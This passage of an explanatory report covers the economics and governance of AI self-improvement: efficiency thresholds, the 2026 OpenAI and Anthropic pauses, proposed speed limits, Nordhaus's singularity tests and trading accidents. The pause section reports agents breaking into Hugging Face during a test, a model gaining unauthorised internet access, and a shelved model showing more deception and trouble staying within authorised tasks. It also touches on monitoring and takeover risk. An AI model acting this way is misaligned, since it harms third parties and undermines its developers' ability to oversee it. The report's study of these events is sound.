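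The same number matters a great deal in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Their threshold of 15 per cent comes from the estimate that efficiency tripled each year. Other published estimates, with everything else in the calculation unchanged, give very different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed from each extra point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
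| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The two lowest rates are Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for small and large models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the sixfold rate, and tenfold was the best guess of Epoch AI's reviewer. The 9 per cent gain from the staff survey would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold with sixfold growth and above it with tenfold growth. Naam's 1.5 to 3 per cent would be too low in every row. The thresholds would be higher if research effort has lately grown faster than threefold a year, which is likely now that companies run so many AI researchers.

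The most useful measurement would therefore be how quickly the leading companies reduce the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of ability, because that compute determines how many AI researchers a fixed amount of hardware can run. Tadepalli's best direct estimate, a 3.2-fold improvement a year, comes from the prices of a small number of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. The companies could calculate the figure for their own models from records they already have.

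Even a precise figure would be limited evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because the companies achieved their past gains while their compute was growing, and Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that some of those gains depended on that growth. A high rate would be strong evidence only if it continued on fixed hardware, where Whitfill and Wu's σ becomes important.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to estimate σ. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, although this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

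## Pauses and proposed speed limits in 2026

Models of self-improvement explain the pace of AI progress by ideas, researchers and compute, and leave out the possibility that the people in charge will decide to slow down. Vinge thought such decisions would make no difference, because anyone who held back would only let somebody else get there first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back for weeks at a time, and senior people at both companies proposed limits for the whole industry.

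### What the laboratories stopped

In July, days before Altman announced the singularity, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The hack led to the first halt. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models on research jobs that let them execute code or reach the internet, then worked out job by job which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives another reason for caution: early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

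By then OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some of the slowdown will continue because the monitoring that OpenAI now requires uses very roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitors. Hardware that once ran 120 copies of a model can therefore run about 100.

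The second halt ran from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at most two months after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

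Anthropic took longer to slow down. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

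### Did progress slow?

The public data show no slowdown. In an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. AI produced a surge of mathematical results in October, just after the second halt ended. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored well above the company's best public model.

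However, the halts were too short to show up in such data. If OpenAI had made no progress during the 25 days of its two halts, its prediction error would have ended up only about 0.01 higher, an eighth of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first halt also affected reinforcement learning, which this measure leaves out. The halts probably delayed OpenAI's research by anywhere from days to a few weeks, but nobody outside the company can see the delay in its results.

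### The open letter and Amodei's waiting period

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they included chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories thought the world had no way to slow all frontier AI development at once, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

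Amodei went further in September, in an essay that called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the companies that build the most capable models. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks powerful AI can be built safely and because authoritarian states might build it first.

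Amodei's most specific proposal would require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days.

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle of improvement, and could add to the length of every cycle. This minimum would rule out the singularity that Ord described, which needs cycles that shrink towards zero. In his example, each cycle makes AI 50 per cent more efficient.

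| Compulsory wait | Yearly growth if a cycle otherwise takes 90 days | Yearly growth if a cycle otherwise takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2-fold | 2.7 million-fold |
| 14 days | 4.1-fold | about 480-fold |
| 60 days | 2.7-fold | 8.3-fold |
| 90 days | 2.3-fold | 4.4-fold |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference while a cycle takes months. The longer wait would slow progress noticeably even now, and would slow it far more if AI made the cycles very short. But the table probably overstates the effect, because the older models could keep doing research during the wait, and a company might make each new model a bigger improvement to compensate.

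### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. (Models work with pieces of words.) The loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.3 if the model gave it one tenth. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that because real text is partly unpredictable.

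On OpenAI's test data, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate METR measured for 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had become better, by some concrete standard, at understanding and monitoring their models.

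Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to using loss alone. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its loss hardly changes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

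| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also expects a limit to give companies a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes his remaining objection, which is that companies could spend the time looking for better training methods. Kaplan would prefer to combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

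*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains why better algorithms are a problem for such a limit. If companies stopped training stronger models for six months but kept improving their algorithms, they could use all the improvements at once when the limit ended, and might return to something close to the old trend. A company could also cheat by training a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would have an infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

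Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, since even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and a weak standard is easier to improve than none. Their objection about stored-up algorithms applies less to the limit proposed in Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026). That limit would restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. It would be hard to get around if experiments are the bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, but much less effective if AI researchers can easily make up for missing experiments.

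### Courts and Congress

Others want to slow AI whether the companies agree or not. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, California itself sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. The state's case could slow AI research indirectly by making it expensive for companies to be careless.

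Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. Axios reported in December that his adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei notes, however, that the White House had already called for steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan.

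Sacks's charge fits the plan's audits and risk assessments better than its waiting period. A large company can pay for audits and assessments more easily than a start-up can, but a waiting period would be hardest on whichever company had the strongest model, and in 2026 that could well have been Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf wants regulation, but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company he thought was winning the race.

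The government can also delay or suspend a model's release without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted who could use the models, which is much easier to enforce than a limit on research inside a company.

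### Can anyone afford to slow down?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the case against restraint as a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer that both slow down, but if only one does, it loses customers and staff to the other, so each keeps racing. Anthropic's numbers fit this account, since it asks for a legally required wait at least four times as long as the one it has chosen for itself.

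The same problem exists between countries. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American law required a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation of models and China ignored it, a lead of that size would last two to six generations, other things being equal. It might last longer, because Chinese laboratories learn partly by copying American ones and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls on chips, which make it harder for China to catch up.

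Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, said in a November lecture that there was "really no evidence" that AI progress would slow in the next four years (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He thought it reasonably likely that progress would continue for another ten years, and that self-improvement could speed it up. He also sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years, which is a strong reason to slow development deliberately even if it doesn't slow by itself.

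Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted. The usual view in July was that no company could risk halting alone, but within three weeks OpenAI announced that it had. Anthropic followed in November, though no law required it to. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei's announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not object. Amodei argues that good practice can spread between companies because they compete for employees who care about it. The order of events is consistent with that, but both companies may have been reacting to the same dangers that summer.

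Companies have already chosen to delay their own work, so the popular claim that nothing will slow AI is too strong. Vinge's claim that the technology will arrive anyway is harder to test. OpenAI resumed training once it had better safeguards, and Anthropic planned to start its next model in January. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But halts of a few weeks don't show what a company would do if it had to stop for much longer.

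## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If machines start to transform the economy, national statistics should eventually show it, whatever AI companies report about their own research. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, worked out which statistics to watch and published his tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). An earlier draft (Nordhaus, 2017) sets out the data in detail and concludes that the singularity is "not near".

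By Nordhaus's test, the singularity has arrived when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than four years. American business output has grown by about 2.7 per cent a year since 2019, a rate at which it doubles in 26 years.

### Two routes to explosive growth

Cheap computing alone doesn't make an economy grow quickly. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth over those decades was ordinary. People also need food, housing and transport, which take labour, energy and materials to produce. The effect of cheap computing on growth depends on how easily information can replace other goods in what people buy, or other inputs in what firms produce.

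The first route is through consumer demand. Suppose productivity rises 20 per cent a year in information goods, such as software and online services, and 1 per cent a year in everything else. If consumers divide their spending equally between the two, consumption grows by about 10.5 per cent a year. If falling prices lead them to spend 90 per cent of their money on information goods, growth rises to about 18 per cent. But if they buy only a little more as prices fall, so that information goods shrink to 10 per cent of their spending, growth drops to about 3 per cent. Consumption can't grow faster than the information sector, so this route can speed up growth without causing a singularity.

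The second route runs through production, and has no such ceiling. Nordhaus uses a standard equation:

growth of output = α × (growth in capital's productivity + growth in the amount of capital) + (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is capital's share of income, and capital means machines and software. If machines can easily replace workers (an elasticity of substitution above 1), firms use more and more machines as they improve, and α rises towards 1. Labour then hardly matters. Machines produce output, owners invest part of it in more machines, and the machines keep getting better. The equation becomes

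growth of output = *h* + *s* × (output / capital)

where *h* is the yearly improvement in machines and *s* is the share of output that people invest. Since each machine produces more every year, the last term keeps rising. If *h* is 10 per cent, *s* is 20 per cent and output starts at a third of the capital stock, the economy grows by 17 per cent a year at first, by 28 per cent ten years later and by 59 per cent ten years after that. This is a double exponential, so output remains finite at every date.

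In Nordhaus's simulation, machines improve by 10 per cent a year, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, even though capital receives almost all the income. Workers' tiny share of an enormous total would make them rich but might leave them with little influence.

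### What Nordhaus found

Nordhaus tested the demand route by comparing prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year, rather than accelerating it.

He applied six tests to the production route.

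| Test | Evidence | Result | Projected date of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Published estimates and recent data | Unclear | None |
| Is productivity growth rising? | US productivity, 1890–2014 | No | None |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | US national accounts, 1948–2015 | Yes | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Is capital growing ever faster than output? | US capital stock since 1960 | No | None |
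| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | US private assets, 1960–2012 | Yes | More than a century away |
| Do official statistics miss a productivity boom? | Productivity outside information technology, to 2014 | No | None |

The first test matters most because the production route works only if the elasticity is above 1. Nordhaus found that the best estimates for the whole economy were close to 1 and too imprecise to show whether the elasticity was above or below it.

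Nordhaus's clearest negative result was on growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital can't explain. It was fastest in the 1950s and only about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014.

The date of 2100 comes from a simple extrapolation. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. The share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and Nordhaus projected that trend forward until the share reached 80 per cent. He called this method "primitive", and it is, because his own theory predicts that the share should rise faster over time. The projection assumes that the existing trend continues, so it is a weak forecast of what AI will do.

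### The same tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. In the update of 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

Of the measures Nordhaus tested, productivity growth has improved the most since he wrote. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.3 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 per cent a year in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so growth has returned to normal after a poor decade. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but the bureau had first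 estimated 3.6 per cent, and the increase over the whole year was 2.4 per cent.

Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that productivity grew 2.7 per cent in 2025 and thinks the economy is starting to "harvest" its investment in AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that through 2025 output grew at about the same rate as in 2013–2019, while labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. Firms could produce that pattern just by cutting surplus hours after a downturn. Capital also grew more slowly, which is odd if firms were replacing workers with machines.

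CSIS's figures don't rule out that AI helped. But a singularity requires output to accelerate, and producing the same output in fewer hours doesn't meet that requirement. The Stanford lab still rates output growth as neutral.

Capital's share of income has kept rising. In the third quarter of 2026 workers received 52.7 per cent of business output, the lowest share since records began in 1947, which left 47.3 per cent for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about 2096, almost exactly when he expected. It would have to rise nearly four times as fast to reach that level by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

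The Stanford lab counts the rise in capital's share as strong evidence, but it compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an old trend that continues can earn the highest rating. Capital's share was already rising before language models existed, and it can also rise for reasons unrelated to machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured increase comes from housing and from companies charging higher mark-ups. The figure for business excludes most of the housing effect but still includes the effect of higher mark-ups.

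The results for investment have changed too. Nordhaus was surprised to find that computers and related equipment made up a falling share of capital. By 2026 their share of business equipment had recovered to the level of the early 2000s. Software and research have kept growing as a share of business assets.

The Stanford lab drops the test of whether capital is outgrowing output, because it isn't clear which way the ratio of capital to output should move. Firms might build up machines before the machines produce much, but later each machine would produce more and more, so capital would fall relative to output. In Nordhaus's final equation, output per unit of capital also rises without limit.

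Nordhaus's most direct test of the production route measures the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counting payments all the way down the supply chain. If that share reached 100 per cent for electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid human labour anywhere in the chain. It is flat or falling slightly. So although companies are buying many computers, people are still about as necessary for making them as before.

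### Weak links

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person could do, but that productivity would not accelerate much. Nordhaus thinks the second prediction is wrong if the first is right. Many economists would agree, but they expect a very different result if computers can do most, but not all, of what a person can do.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in 2017 that growth depends on bottlenecks, which are tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Economists call these tasks weak links.

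Software, for example, makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If a firm spends $2 of every $100 on software, and software becomes free while nothing else changes, the firm can make the same product for $98. It can then make about 2 per cent more for its original $100. Unlimited free software would therefore make the whole economy only about 2 per cent richer. The gain would be larger if firms could substitute software for other inputs, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so.

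This is Amdahl's law with costs in place of hours. Output doubles if half of all costs fall to zero, becomes 10 times as large if 90 per cent do, and 100 times as large if 99 per cent do. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last tasks to become free. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but make its dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

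Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tested the idea against American history. They estimate that at any given task the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. A machine that is as good as a worker when it replaces them will therefore be about 80 per cent more productive than the worker 20 years later. Most of the gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises their finding that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth.

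Economists' projections are cautious by the standards of AI companies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes one in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable after 2100. Four per cent over 14 years adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would be very hard to see in the official figures.

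### How fast could the weak links disappear?

The usual reply is that the limit rises as machines take over more tasks. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft. When it goes from two pilots to one, output per pilot doubles, but when it goes from one to none, output per pilot has no limit. People have stayed employed through earlier waves of automation by inventing new tasks for themselves, such as programming, but Nordhaus points out that sufficiently intelligent machines could automate the new tasks faster than people thought of them.

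Amdahl's law supports both sides, depending on how quickly AI takes over more tasks. If the share of costs that AI has made free rises from 50 to 90 per cent, output becomes five times as large. That adds about 4 per cent a year to growth if it takes 40 years, and more than 17 per cent a year if it takes ten. Weak links are the same in both cases, so we can't use them alone to predict whether growth will be fast or slow.

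Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, disagrees with him mainly on this point in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In Jones's fastest scenario, every kind of machine improves as chips did under Moore's law, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent because he or she thinks automation will come sooner. Either rate would be extraordinary, since the economy would double in less than six years at 13 per cent and in less than three at 30 per cent.

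A model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) produces runaway growth without Nordhaus's assumption that machines easily replace labour. A larger economy generates more data, the data improve automation, and automation makes the economy larger. Neither data nor investment in machines is enough alone, but they reinforce each other. The model shows that an elasticity of substitution below 1 doesn't rule out a singularity. It gives no date for one, and the result depends on additional data remaining useful no matter how much the economy already has.

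AI has so far made fast progress on work done at a computer. Lorry driving, nursing and housebuilding have changed much less, and tasks like these would become the weak links. The evidence therefore favours Jones for the next few years. It is much weaker on what happens by 2040, because nobody has a good estimate of how quickly robots will improve.

### Quiggin's argument from demand

The Australian economist John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion by looking at what people buy. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he thinks anticipated most of the current debate. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, although he could download whole shelves of text in minutes. He argued that people who spend their lives at computers see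 rapid change everywhere, while progress in things like transport has become very slow.

In November he applied the argument to AI in a second post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). Computation keeps getting cheaper, and what matters is how much more of it people buy, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand. Suppose its price halves:

| Elasticity of demand | Amount bought | Total spending |
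|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | Rises by 41% |

Quiggin says that for decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If AI agents become superintelligent, demand will grow fast enough for AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI will transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and have little effect on most others. Society would still benefit, but most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He currently finds the second outcome slightly more plausible, but adds that "no one can tell for sure".

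His argument is a useful warning for investors, because a company can sell far more computation every year and still see its revenue fall. It is less convincing as a forecast of growth, because the past elasticity describes demand for computers that helped people work. An AI agent that could do a whole job would compete for the money that employers now spend on wages, which is more than half of business output. Demand for it could be much more elastic.

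### What investors seem to expect

Unlike official statistics, which describe the recent past, financial markets reflect what people expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon should be less willing to save. If you will be much richer in ten years, you have little reason to go without things now. If AI might kill everyone, you have even less reason. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

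A simplified textbook formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

"Real" means after inflation, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1 and impatience is 1 per cent, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction would add 5 percentage points.

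Real rates have never been close to that high in modern America. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since, and the Stanford lab now counts the ten-year real rate as mild evidence of a transformation. But that rate is still within its historical range, and government borrowing can also push rates up, so this small rise may have nothing to do with AI.

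News about AI hasn't moved rates in the expected direction either. Long-term American bond yields tended to fall in the weeks after major AI models came out in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have concluded that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

A guest argument in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to the theory, on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of the same goods, or goods that don't exist yet. Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for ageing has a strong reason to save for it, and if enough people thought this way, interest rates would fall.

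Other savers might want to own as much as possible when AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accept lower returns from productive capital because wealth will be worth more to them after the breakthrough. Interest rates could then rise well before the breakthrough. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that most investors don't expect a breakthrough soon, though those investors could be wrong.

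Technology companies seem to expect much more than bondholders do. Wachter and Wachter note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five biggest American spenders risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. They calculate that investment on the scale projected through 2027 makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold.

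Companies and bondholders could both be right. If the AI sector made up 2 per cent of the economy's costs and became 2.7 times as productive, with nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about 1.3 per cent.

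## Automated trading and control of financial markets

Computer programs already do much of the trading in financial markets, so people who expect machines to run the economy often expect them to start there. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), an article for The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell repeated Good's argument and wrote that "one can imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets", as well as out-inventing researchers and manipulating political leaders. They didn't explain how a machine would do this or claim that it would then run the markets, and a machine could outsmart markets without controlling them, as successful hedge funds do.

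In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, listed earning money among the abilities that a superintelligent machine could use to gain others, because it could spend the money on hardware, services and influence. Trading would lead to control only if the machine kept beating other traders and nobody could stop it or take its winnings.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

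Trading programs can move a whole market without being intelligent. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

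The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only electronically and follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

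| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The price falls 3 per cent in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
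| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to recover. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices. |

The fund company's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, its target for the next was 4,500. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, the target rose to 9,000, even though no new investor wanted to buy. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, trading by hand and with several programs that took account of price, but this time it took about 20 minutes.

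Individual shares had a separate crisis, which began when programs stopped trading. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could check what was wrong. At some firms, staff then tried to replace the programs by trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares. Other firms withdrew completely. The only remaining offers to buy or sell some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and trades went through at prices as low as a penny and as high as $100,000.

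Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records of every E-mini trade to find out whether the fastest traders had behaved unusually. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about 34 per cent of trading volume over the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day of the crash. As prices fell, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts at a time, so they were not going to absorb that difference.

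Kirilenko and colleagues found little change in how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices as the market fell, so the programs seem to have followed their usual pattern. On ordinary days, these traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell, probably by accepting offers that slower traders had not yet updated. Other firms that normally acted as intermediaries did change their behaviour. A crash can therefore happen while the fastest programs are working normally.

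### Knight Capital

At Knight Capital, by contrast, a program malfunctioned. Knight was a broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it lost more than $460 million:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares an order had already traded, and didn't test Power Peg again.
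2. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
3. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending new orders after it had filled the customers' orders.
4. Staff tried to fix the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg there too.

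Within about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 small orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. In the shares of 37 companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of the total and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

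People had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. A rule that the SEC adopted six months after the flash crash also required brokers to have controls against such errors. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under that rule.

### Who had control?

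In both accidents, programs had some kinds of economic control and people kept the rest.

| Kind of control | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out transactions | Mostly programs | A faulty program |
| Setting prices | Mostly programs, until the exchange's pause | Partly the faulty program, in dozens of shares |
| Deciding where money goes | The fund company decided to sell | Nobody chose the unwanted trades |
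| Owning assets | Investors and trading firms | Knight, which bore the losses |
| Making the rules | Exchanges and regulators | The SEC |

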